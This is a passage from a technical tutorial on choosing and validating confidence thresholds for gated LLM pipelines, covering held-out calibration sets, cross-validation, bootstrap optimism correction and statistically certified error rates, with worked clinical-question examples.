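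One such success is weak evidence of how often scores carry over to the private questions. The entry finished fifth, and a team whose score had fallen sharply on those questions would have had less reason to publish its method.

### How far the reassuring results reach

Burleigh and Ranjit et al. both call the optimism in their studies negligible. This is probably right for a single threshold with only a handful of possible values, tuned on a few thousand cases. The finding does not carry over to gated pipelines in general, because studies with enough cases to measure the bias by cross-validation are not typical. For the misplaced tubes and the self-consistency gate, the researchers say they had too few cases to measure the bias, and in theory the bias is largest in small studies.

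The checks also cover only the last choice a team made. Cross-validating a threshold does not remove any inflation from choosing the prompt, the confidence score or the value of k on the same cases. In the search over 600 combinations described earlier, the choice among 20 pipelines alone inflated the result by 4.2 points, all of which would remain after cross-validating the threshold. Burleigh used a single confidence prompt, so this concern is smaller there than for a team that tried dozens.

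Sunaryono's results suggest a rough way to judge a published gain from a smaller study. The results come from selection on up to 1,800 cases. Chance differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so on 200 cases these differences would be about three times as large. A gain of 1.5 points or less on 200 cases would then be about as likely to be false as real, and this includes the invented clinical cascade's gain of three answers out of 200 (1.5 points). Only a gain of more than 6 points would be as safe as a gain of more than 2 points was on 1,800 cases. The conversion is crude because it applies results for tabular models to confidence gates.

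## Choosing the threshold on separate data, or reporting every threshold

A team with 300 labelled questions can avoid selection optimism by choosing the threshold on some of them and measuring the result on the rest. It can also set the threshold without using any labels from its study, or publish results for every threshold and leave the choice to readers.

### The held-out procedure

Suppose the team uses 100 of its 300 cases as a calibration set and the other 200 as a test set.

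1. The team writes down the metric it will maximise, the settings it will try and a rule for breaking ties.
2. It splits the cases at random by patient or document, so that all questions about one patient's record end up in the same set.
3. It chooses every setting on the calibration set, including the prompt, k, the confidence score and the threshold. If it plans to compare a cascade with the better of two single models, it also decides here which model is better.
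4. It freezes the pipeline.
5. It runs the frozen pipeline and the ungated baseline on the test set once.
6. It reports the difference with an interval, even if the gate did worse.

The second step matters because questions about the same record share its peculiarities. If an odd abbreviation makes the model confidently wrong about a patient, and that patient's questions appear in both the test set and the data used to choose the threshold, the threshold can suit the test set for a reason that will not apply to new patients.

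*Answering the Wrong Question*, a 2026 study of when models should decline to answer, uses a simple version of the third step. The study tested thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on a held-out development set. For each threshold, it added the number of right answers withheld to the number of wrong answers kept, then used the threshold with the lowest total in the main test. On the 200 clinical questions from the first section, the same total is 50 with no gate and 42 at a threshold of 0.50 or 0.60.

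For the sixth step, let g be the number of test cases that only the gated pipeline gets right, and u the number that only the ungated one gets right. With n test cases, the gain is (g − u)/n and its standard error is √(g + u − (g − u)²/n) / n. If g is 12, u is 8 and n is 200, the gain is 2 points with a standard error of 2.2, and the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points.

This calculation is paired because both pipelines answer the same questions. Treating accuracies of 79% and 77% as results from two separate sets of 200 questions would give a standard error of 4.1 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites the same advantage of pairing for comparing models on one test set. The formula works for cascades, which answer every case. For selective accuracy, the team can resample whole patients or documents from the test set, keep the threshold fixed, and recompute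 the gain each time.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that a held-out estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the held-out data. When a team chooses the threshold on separate data, lucky test answers cannot influence the choice, so the test score is right on average for that threshold. A useless gate will show a loss about as often as a gain. Threshold regret remains, because the team may still choose a poor threshold from 100 calibration cases.

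### What the split costs

If exactly one of the two pipelines is right on 10% of cases and the gain is near zero, the standard error of the gain is √(0.1/n), where n is the number of test cases. It would be 1.8 points with all 300 cases and is 2.2 points with the 200 left after the split, so the 95% interval widens from about ±3.6 points to ±4.4.

In return, the team removes a bias that would average 1.3 points for the useless gate if the team tried every threshold on all 300 cases. That is worthwhile, but neither design can reliably detect a gain of one or two points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,000 test cases.

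The second problem is that the pipeline's users tend to get a worse threshold. When the accuracy curve has a clear peak, regret shrinks like n^(−2/3), so choosing the threshold on 100 cases instead of 300 roughly doubles it. The team could choose again on all 300 cases after the test and would usually get a better threshold, but its published result would then describe a different one. Resampling methods are meant to avoid both problems by using every case for choosing and for scoring.

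The drawbacks of choosing the threshold on separate data are very small when data is plentiful. If a team with 10,000 cases sets aside 2,000 to choose the threshold, its standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.35 points.

### A frozen threshold: VidHalLoc

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) followed this procedure when introducing VidHalLoc, a benchmark for software that detects false statements about videos. Each item pairs a true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. A detector gets the item right only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one.

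Four of the detectors return a score, so they need a threshold. For each, Chen and colleagues tried the boundaries between observed scores on 100 items from 100 videos and kept the one that classified the most items correctly, breaking ties by a fixed sequence of rules. They then applied that threshold unchanged to 800 items from 436 other videos. Because one video could supply several items, they resampled whole videos to calculate their intervals.

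| Detector | Frozen threshold | Items right, calibration | Items right, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 0.265 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| PAC-S | 0.756 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Owl-Con | 0.531 | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| FIFA | 0.800 | 36.0% | 34.6% |

All four detectors did worse on the test items, by 3.9 points on average. Selection optimism probably explains part of the drop, but the calibration and test sets may also have differed in difficulty. The test set has 100 items from each of eight categories, and Owl-Con's success ranged from 12% on items about the order of events to 67% on items about whether something was present. Chen and colleagues do not give the mix of categories in the calibration set. Chance alone could move a percentage based on 100 items by several points.

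Owl-Con scores higher than FIFA on the calibration data but lower on the test data. Their test intervals overlap heavily, so neither ranking is reliable.

Even when a frozen threshold meets an accuracy floor on the calibration set, accuracy may fall below that floor on new cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk at such a threshold as a separate statistical question, one that methods with error guarantees address.

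### Thresholds that need no labels from the study

A team can spend all its labelled cases on testing if it gets the threshold from somewhere else. One source is the relative cost of mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a withheld answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. Keeping an answer that has probability p of being right is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

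p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold should therefore be 0.5 if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, 0.8 if the penalty is four times the reward, and 0.9 if it is nine times the reward. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that answers scored 0.8, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

The conventional threshold of 0.5 suits calibrated scores when both kinds of error matter equally, and it can be a poor choice otherwise. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé prompted Qwen3-32B to state its confidence on a sentiment-classification dataset. It gave only eight different values, and the lowest was 0.6, so a gate at 0.5 would have kept every answer. Some scores are not probabilities. EMScore and PAC-S measure the similarity between a text and a video, and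 judging from their calibrated thresholds, a cut-off of 0.5 would probably reject almost everything under EMScore and accept almost everything under PAC-S.

A team can also set the threshold to produce a particular review workload. If clinicians can review 30% of answers, the team collects scores on unlabelled questions and puts the threshold at the 30th percentile. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which describes a method for abandoning unpromising chains of reasoning, tests this approach by repeatedly splitting its test data in half, setting a threshold on one half to reach a target abstention rate, and measuring the rate on the other half. The measured rate missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average in every setting. Setting the threshold this way controls how many answers go to review, but not how many of the kept answers are right.

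In *SENTRA*, a paper on detecting text written by language models, Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another way to avoid labelling. They call a threshold of 0.50 "arbitrary", and for real deployments they tune the threshold to a chosen false positive rate on web pages from before the release of GPT-2. People wrote almost all of those pages, so nearly every page the detector flags is a false positive.

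Prespecified thresholds cannot cause selection optimism, but they can cause large regret. A team that tests at 0.5, is disappointed with the result and moves to 0.7 is no longer using a prespecified threshold.

### When conditions change

A threshold that works on a held-out test set can still fail on a different population. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six ways of detecting wrong answers from four small language models, with 200 answers in each of three domains. For each method, Cherif chose the threshold with the highest F1 in one domain and applied it to the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and sensitivity (the share of wrong answers that are flagged).

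The first three rows below give Cherif's results, averaged over the six methods. The last row is a calculation for a detector that flags every answer. Its sensitivity is 1 and its precision equals the error rate r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r).

| Threshold chosen on | F1 on commonsense (2.5% wrong) | F1 on open-domain (74% wrong) | F1 on scientific (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
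| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The spread from 0.06 to 0.85 mostly reflects the domains' error rates rather than a failure of transfer. Flagging everything would produce an even wider spread, and would beat the thresholds chosen on open-domain or scientific questions in two of the three domains. Cherif also attributes the pattern mainly to class frequencies. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly warns about comparing F1 between datasets with different shares of hallucinated text.

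Comparisons within a column are fairer because the error rate stays the same. On scientific questions, F1 was 0.85 with a threshold chosen on scientific questions and 0.39 with one chosen on commonsense questions. The commonsense domain had only five wrong answers out of 200, so its thresholds flagged too few answers when errors were common. Five errors are also far too few for choosing a threshold reliably, which may explain part of the drop in F1.

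If the score still ranks answers well in the new setting, the team can restore the gate by choosing a new threshold on a few hundred cases from that setting. But sometimes the score itself fails, and then no threshold can help. In *CHORD* (2026), three kinds of detector trained on one model's internal activations did well on that model, but their AUROC fell close to chance on other models of similar size. Other detectors transfer much better. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, the average AUROC fell only from 0.840 to 0.808 on text from a language model left out of training.

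### Using the same test set again

Suppose the team runs its frozen cascade on the 200 test cases and finds no gain. It rewrites the prompt, chooses a new threshold on the calibration set and runs the test again. Each round follows the procedure, but if the team reports the best of five rounds, it has selected among five pipelines on the test set. If the pipelines are equally accurate and each pair disagrees on 10% of cases, the reported accuracy will be 1.8 points too high on average, the same as without a calibration set.

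Dwork and colleagues distinguish between a list of candidates fixed in advance and an adaptive search, in which earlier test results shape later candidates. A fixed list is much easier to correct for. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a test set can score T models from a fixed list, with all T results within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, if it contains

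n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

cases. For ten models, a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 1,200 cases. The formula does not cover an adaptive search. Drawing a fresh test set for every round does, but it takes T times as many cases, or about 12,000 in total.

Dwork and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy called Thresholdout, in which a program controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this, which reveals very little about the held-out cases. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The guarantees depend on the size of the held-out set, so the method suits a large benchmark better than a set of 200 clinical questions.

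The evidence on how much harm test-set reuse does in practice is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle competitions, where entrants see scores on one test set throughout and the organisers use a second set once at the end. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals substantial overfitting to the first test set. However, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that researchers who built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 found little or no overfitting from reuse. Accuracy generally fell on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

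ImageNet's size helps to explain this. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, with hundreds of published results and probably thousands of further queries. If two models disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.14 points on 50,000 cases, 0.9 points on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, and 2.2 points on 200 cases. Chance therefore has little effect on rankings on ImageNet, but on MedQA the standard error is about the size of many published gains.

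### Reporting every threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by publishing the full curve of selective accuracy against coverage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for example, reports accuracy at abstention rates from 5% to 90%. Each point on the curve is about as trustworthy as a result at one prespecified coverage. But a deployed gate operates at a single point, and a hospital that picks the point with the highest accuracy from the published curve reintroduces selection optimism.

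Many papers reduce the curve to its area or report AUROC. Plyler and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning a threshold, though critical in practice, is mostly a separate problem from judging a classifier's overall quality. That is reasonable for comparing scores, but these summaries don't measure how well anyone can set the threshold. In the VidHalLoc tests, Owl-Con had a slightly higher AUROC than FIFA (0.68 vs. 0.66) but got slightly fewer items right at its frozen threshold.

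The area can also depend on how researchers draw the curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the kept answers against the share rejected. When a score takes only a few values, the curve has only a few real points. Linear interpolation joins them with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next available threshold. The table gives their average areas for Qwen3-32B over four datasets, with ranks in brackets.

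| Confidence score | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence for the top two labels | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of several stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

An extreme case explains the reversal. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. Any threshold then keeps either every answer or none, and by convention accuracy is 100% when the gate rejects everything. A straight line from 70% to 100% gives an area of 0.85, even though the score contains no information, while the stepwise area is 0.70.

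Even the stepwise area does not show where the usable thresholds are. On the sentiment dataset, one threshold on Qwen3-32B's stated confidence rejected 23.6% of answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject another 16% of the answers because the first threshold fell a tenth of a point short, and could see this only from the curve itself. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit of the stated confidence by its token probability, which produced many more distinct scores and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of answers rejected.

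Reporting a threshold-free metric such as AUROC does not remove the bias from choosing the best of several confidence scores on the test set. With 150 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.78 is roughly 0.04. If a team compares ten equally good scores whose AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate will be about 0.04 too high on average. The team can avoid this by choosing the score on the calibration set, or by publishing all ten curves without singling out the best.

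## Cross-validation and bootstrap correction when data are scarce

A team with only 200 labelled cases can hardly spare a third of them for choosing a threshold. Cross-validation lets it use all 200 for both choosing and scoring, without letting any case influence the threshold applied to it. Bootstrap correction instead chooses and scores the threshold on the same cases, then estimates the resulting optimism and subtracts it.

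### Choosing on four folds, scoring on the fifth

If the language model and its confidence score are fixed, the procedure is short.

1. The team runs the models on every case once and stores the answers and scores.
2. It divides the cases at random into five folds, keeping all cases from one patient or document together.
3. It sets one fold aside and finds the threshold that does best on the other four.
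4. It applies that threshold to the fold it set aside and records the pipeline's answers.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every fold has had its turn.
6. It pools the 200 recorded answers and calculates the metric once.

In the clinical cascade from the first section, we chose a threshold of 0.80 by sweeping over all 200 questions, and the cascade then answered 11 more questions correctly than the small model alone. Suppose we split the questions into five folds of 40, as shown below, and break ties in favor of the lower threshold because it escalates fewer cases. The table omits thresholds that were never the best.

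| Fold set aside | Gain on other folds at 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 | Chosen threshold | Gain on the fold set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.70 | 1 |

The cross-validated gain is 9 correct answers, or 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for the sweep. The cascade's lead over the large model shrinks from three answers to one. Another random split into folds could give a slightly different result.

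### Why a useless gate gains nothing on average

The useless gate showed an average false gain of 3.11 cases when the team tried every threshold on all 200 cases. Cross-validation brings that average to zero. Let tⱼ be the threshold chosen without fold j, and let Gⱼ(tⱼ) be the number of right answers it gains in fold j. The cases in fold j had no influence on tⱼ, and every threshold has a true gain of zero. Therefore

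E[Gⱼ(tⱼ) | the other four folds] = 0

for every fold, and the five gains add up to zero on average. The chosen thresholds are related, since any two of them come from largely the same cases, but averages add up whether or not the quantities are independent.

By the same reasoning, when a gate does help, the cross-validated gain equals, on average, the true gain of thresholds chosen on 160 cases. The team will deploy a threshold chosen on all 200, which is usually a little better. If the accuracy curve has a clear peak, regret (the accuracy lost by missing the best threshold) is about 16% larger with 160 cases than with 200, so the estimate is slightly too low on average.

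The cross-validated estimate is right on average but imprecise. In the simplest version of the useless gate, the team considers only "never escalate" and "always escalate", and each fold contains four of the 20 disagreements. The cross-validated gain then has a standard deviation of 3.6 cases, or 1.8 points. The uncorrected gain has a root-mean-square error of 3.2 cases around the true value of zero, so on a single dataset it is, if anything, closer. But its errors are all upward, so they don't cancel out across many papers as cross-validated errors do.

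### Does cross-validation help if the model never changes?

Nested cross-validation removes the optimism caused by selecting a setting, even when the model is fixed, because it repeats the selection without the scored cases. Fang and colleagues write that it "does not provide the same benefits" for prompts as for models that researchers retrain, because a fixed model gives the same prediction for a case whichever fold the case is in. The predictions do stay the same, but the selected setting can still change from fold to fold. In the table above, the threshold was 0.80 three times and 0.70 twice.

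When the model is fixed, choosing a threshold does not require an inner cross-validation loop. That loop would score each threshold on parts of the four selection folds and average the results. Because nothing is retrained, the average is just the threshold's accuracy on the four folds.

To avoid selection bias, Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the labelled data to draft prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and 20–30% for the final estimate. With 200 labelled cases, only 40 to 60 would be left for the final estimate. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points on 50 cases and 2.8 on 200.

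The split is better for choices that a program cannot repeat. A researcher who reads the errors and rewrites the prompt can't do this five times without remembering the earlier rounds. One compromise is to draft prompts on a small part of the data, fix the list of candidates, and cross-validate the choice among them on the rest.

### Nested cross-validation for trained scores

Some scores come from a trained classifier, such as the one Alves and Vermeersch fitted to a model's internal state. If a team trains such a classifier on four folds and picks a threshold from its scores on those same folds, the scores will be too optimistic and the threshold may work poorly on the fifth. The fifth fold would still give a fair estimate of the pipeline's performance, but the pipeline would be worse than necessary. To choose a good threshold, the team needs scores for cases the classifier was not trained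 on, which an inner cross-validation loop provides.

In the full algorithm, a configuration is one combination of prompt, input features and classifier settings. For each outer fold, the team does the following:

1. It sets the outer fold aside and divides the remaining cases into, say, three inner folds.
2. For each configuration, it trains the score on two inner folds, scores the third, and rotates until every remaining case has a score.
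3. It picks the configuration and threshold that do best on these scores.
4. It retrains the score with that configuration on all the remaining cases.
5. It applies the retrained score and the chosen threshold to the outer fold and records the pipeline's answers.

The team pools the recorded answers from all outer folds to calculate the metric. It runs the inner steps once more on the whole dataset to build the pipeline it will use.

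*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the number of models to train as the number of outer folds times (inner folds × configurations + 1). Five outer folds, three inner folds and 20 configurations require 5 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 305 models. Training that many takes little compute when each model is a small classifier working on stored activations.

If a team searches over prompts, values of k and thresholds without training anything, the outer loop alone removes the optimism, provided the team repeats the entire search in every fold. An inner loop can still improve the choice by scoring each prompt on cases that were not used to set its threshold. Without it, comparing prompts at their own best thresholds favours a prompt whose confidence score takes 100 values over one whose score takes three, because the first has many more thresholds that could score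 well by chance.

Nested cross-validation is usually credited to Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that Stone had already described the same method under another name. Varma and Simon added a measurement of the bias. They generated datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random features that carried no information about the class, so every classifier's true error rate was 50%. The lowest cross-validated error found during tuning averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. Nested cross-validation gave 54.2% for the first type.

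A likely cause of the extra 4.2 points is that removing one sample from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. Varma and Simon attribute the extra points to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot be the reason, because on pure noise a classifier is wrong half the time however many samples it learns from. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, recommend folds with roughly the same class proportions as the whole dataset. For a gate, that means spreading the wrong answers evenly across folds.

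There is little evidence from language model scores. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Manifold* that standard cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for one model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the standard procedure used a fixed setting, so these differences do not measure selection optimism.

### One threshold for the whole pool

A common mistake, already seen in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, is to cross-validate the score but not the threshold. The team scores each case with a classifier trained on the other folds, but then picks the threshold that performs best on the whole pool. If the score is useless, the average false gain is again 3.11 cases. The team can truthfully report that it used cross-validated scores, so readers need to check which data it used to choose the threshold.

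Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *Overfitting in Model Selection and Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of a similar mistake with a conventional classifier that had two settings. They compared choosing the settings once on all the data, then keeping them fixed during cross-validation, with choosing them again within each fold. The first method gave a lower error rate on all 13 of their benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

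Choosing each fold's threshold from the out-of-fold scores of the other folds is much better, but some leakage remains. For example, the scores in fold 2 come from a classifier trained partly on fold 1, so the labels in fold 1 slightly influence the threshold for fold 1. The inner loop removes that influence.

Another shortcut is to choose a threshold in each fold and score their median on every fold. Every case has then helped set the threshold, so the score is optimistic again. Dwarampudi, Purks and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Framework for Bias-Resistant Machine Learning on Small-Sample Neuroimaging Data*, tried a median threshold alongside their nested procedure, which predicts cognitive risk from the brain scans of 332 patients. The thresholds from their five folds were all 0.39 or 0.40, so using the median probably did little harm.

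They also report a balanced accuracy of 0.660 for their nested procedure and 0.582 for ordinary cross-validation with tuning. They present this as evidence that nesting removes optimism, but optimism would make the ordinary figure the higher one. The nested version also recalibrated the scores and tuned the threshold, which may explain its better result.

### Subtracting the optimism with a bootstrap

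The bootstrap imitates the drawing of a new dataset by resampling the existing one. *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) sets out the most widely used correction, named after the statistician Frank Harrell. For a threshold, it works as follows:

1. The team sweeps thresholds on the original 200 cases and notes the best score, R(c).
2. It draws 200 cases at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
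3. It repeats the sweep on this resample and finds the best threshold there.
4. It subtracts that threshold's score on the original cases from its score on the resample.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and averages the differences.
6. It subtracts this average from R(c).

In symbols, if c₍b₎ is the threshold chosen in resample b and R₍b₎ is the score on that resample, then

corrected score = R(c) − average of [R₍b₎(c₍b₎) − R(c₍b₎)]

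Suppose the best threshold in one resample is 0.90, with an accuracy of 83.0%. The same threshold scores 80.0% on the original clinical questions, a difference of 3 points. If the difference averaged 1 point over 1,000 resamples, subtracting it would lower the reported accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5%.

The correction is incomplete because each resample contains about 63% of the original cases. *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024) describes the remaining overestimation as slight, but it is a substantial part of the bias when the threshold curve is flat. Each resample combines the chance variation in the original data with about the same amount of new variation from resampling, which makes the peak about √2 times as high as the original. Half of that height comes from the new variation, and only this half disappears when the team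 scores the threshold on the original cases. The correction therefore removes about √2/2, or 71%, of the true optimism. For the useless gate, that would be roughly 2.2 of the 3.1 spurious right answers. A similar large-sample calculation gives 79% for a curve with a clear peak.

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid the overlap by choosing a setting on each resample and scoring it only on the cases that were left out. Their method suits a fixed language model well because it requires no retraining. The team makes a table with one row per case and one column per setting. It resamples the rows, finds the best column, scores that column on the rows it did not draw, and averages the scores over a few hundred repetitions. The useless gate again gains nothing on average. However, each choice rests on about 126 different cases out of 200, compared with 160 in five-fold cross-validation, so the estimate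 will tend to be more pessimistic.

### Why an interval has to repeat the selection

A bootstrap interval that keeps the chosen threshold fixed, like those in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, is centred on an inflated score and leaves out the variation from choosing the threshold.

Repeating the sweep in every resample and collecting the best scores centres the interval even further from the true gain. The peak in a resample is about √2 times as high, so the useless gate's interval would centre on a gain of roughly 4.4 cases instead of 3.1. Constructing the interval requires both repeating the selection and correcting for its optimism.

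Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, describe a simple way to compute a confidence interval from the resamples in Harrell's method. They subtract each resample's own difference, rather than the average difference, from R(c), and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval. A fuller version re-estimates the optimism inside each resample. In their simulations, the two versions gave similar intervals unless cases were few relative to the number of predictors, in which case the simple version's interval could be too narrow. Their theory assumes that performance responds smoothly to small changes in the data, but the best threshold can jump from one value to another, so the interval is only approximate for a threshold sweep.

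A bootstrap resample contains several copies of some cases. If a team cross-validates within each resample and the copies land in different folds, the same case is used in both choosing a threshold and scoring it. Keeping all copies of a case in one fold prevents this.

Sunaryono's acceptance rule for model updates chooses an update on two folds, scores it on the third, rotates the folds, and bootstraps the pooled results. Because the bootstrap does not repeat the selection, Sunaryono calls the lower 5% quantile a decision statistic rather than a confidence bound. On the 11 datasets not used to develop the method, accepting an update only if this quantile exceeded half a point still cut the share of false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%.

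Repeating the selection also shows how uncertain the threshold is. Lopes, Sampaio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modified Transudates*, tested a laboratory index for a viral disease in fluid samples from 176 cats. They chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index in each of 3,000 resamples. Half of these cut-offs were between 6.17 and 6.36, but the middle 95% ranged from 3.62 to 17.42. Some of this variation made no difference to measured accuracy. A cut-off of 7.54, fixed in an earlier study, had the same sensitivity and specificity in the full sample as the 6.30 that the sweep selected.

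### What the corrected figure describes

The clinical cascade's cross-validated accuracy of 79.5% combines results at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80. It estimates the average accuracy of pipelines whose thresholds are chosen this way. The team will deploy one threshold, whose true accuracy may be higher or lower. Tsamardinos and colleagues likewise note that cross-validation assesses the learning method rather than the particular model it returns. A separate test set directly measures the accuracy of one frozen threshold. A team that cross-validates should therefore report both the threshold it will use and the thresholds chosen in the folds.

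The cross-validated gain is often close to the final update's gain on the locked data. Sunaryono's rule repeats the selection on all the selection data before deploying an update, and its cross-validated gain was on average 0.34 points lower than the final update's gain on the locked data.

Randomly dividing the data into folds adds noise. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with new folds and averaging the results. The average depends less on any one division, but as Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition adds no new patients. They also warn against treating the standard deviation across folds as a measure of uncertainty. The folds share most of their selection data, so their results are not independent, and dividing that standard deviation by √5 does not give a valid standard error.

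### Averaging over folds or pooling the answers

With folds of equal size, the average of five accuracies is the same as the accuracy of the pooled answers. This is not true of Cohen's kappa, because kappa's correction for chance depends on how common each label is in the cases it covers. Suppose a pipeline and a human grader each make 100 yes-or-no decisions in two folds and agree on 90 in each:

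| | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Fold B | 5 | 85 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |
| Pooled | 50 | 130 | 20 | 58% | 0.76 |

In each row, the disagreements split evenly between the two directions. The same decisions give an average kappa of 0.62 and a pooled kappa of 0.76. Large random folds differ from one another much less than these do, but averaging can still shift kappa slightly. Averaging alone could explain the tiny differences between Burleigh's cross-validated and full-data kappas.

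Averaging across folds is riskier still for selective accuracy. If a gate keeps two answers in one fold, both correct, and 30 in another, 24 of them correct, the average accuracy is 90%, but the pooled accuracy is 26 out of 32, or 81%. A fold in which the gate keeps nothing has no selective accuracy. Sunaryono avoids these problems by adding up the counts from all folds before calculating the metric.

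AUROC is an exception when the score is trained. Each fold's classifier may use a slightly different scale, so comparing a right answer's score from one fold with a wrong answer's score from another can be misleading. It is better to calculate AUROC within each fold and average the results.

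## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A hospital may care less about the best average score than about an error limit, such as at most 5% wrong answers among those its clinicians see. A threshold can meet this limit on a calibration set by luck, so a team can accept one only if a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit would be very unlikely to produce calibration results that good.

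### Certifying one threshold

Suppose a team fixes one threshold in advance, and the gate keeps k calibration answers, all of them right. If 5% or more of kept answers were wrong in the long run, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most 0.95ᵏ. This chance falls to 5% or less when

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The team therefore needs at least 59 kept answers to certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a gate with a true error rate of 5% or more would pass on at most 5% of calibration sets.

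If some kept answers are wrong, the team calculates the chance of seeing so few. For x wrong answers among k and a target error rate α, the p-value is

p = P(Bin(k, α) ≤ x)

where Bin(k, α) is the number of errors in k answers that each have probability α of being wrong. The threshold passes if p is at most δ, the accepted chance of certifying a bad gate. With δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Wrong answers seen | Kept answers needed, 5% target | Kept answers needed, 10% target |
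|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |

Equivalently, a threshold passes the test if the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on its error rate, is no higher than the target. In the clinical example, a threshold of 0.90 keeps 60 answers, of which 4 are wrong. The measured error rate is 6.7%, but the 95% upper bound is 14.6%.

Hoeffding's inequality also handles losses other than right or wrong, but it gives a looser bound and would require 600 answers without an error instead of 59.

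### Testing several thresholds

The guarantee no longer holds if a team tests many thresholds and uses any that passes. Suppose the confidence score is useless and the true error rate is 5% at every threshold. The team tries thresholds that keep 59, 93 and 124 answers, which pass with at most 0, 1 and 2 errors respectively. The strictest threshold passes on 4.85% of calibration sets. It fails but the second passes on another 2.63%, and only the third passes on another 1.78%. The team therefore has a 9.3% chance of certifying a bad gate, and testing more thresholds would raise it further.

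Skipping the upper bound altogether is much worse. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated a rule that picks the loosest threshold whose measured error rate meets the target. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the error rate on new cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

One repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds, m. The chance that any given bad threshold passes is then at most δ/m, so the chance that at least one passes is at most δ, however closely related the thresholds are. The number of errorless answers needed becomes

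k ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

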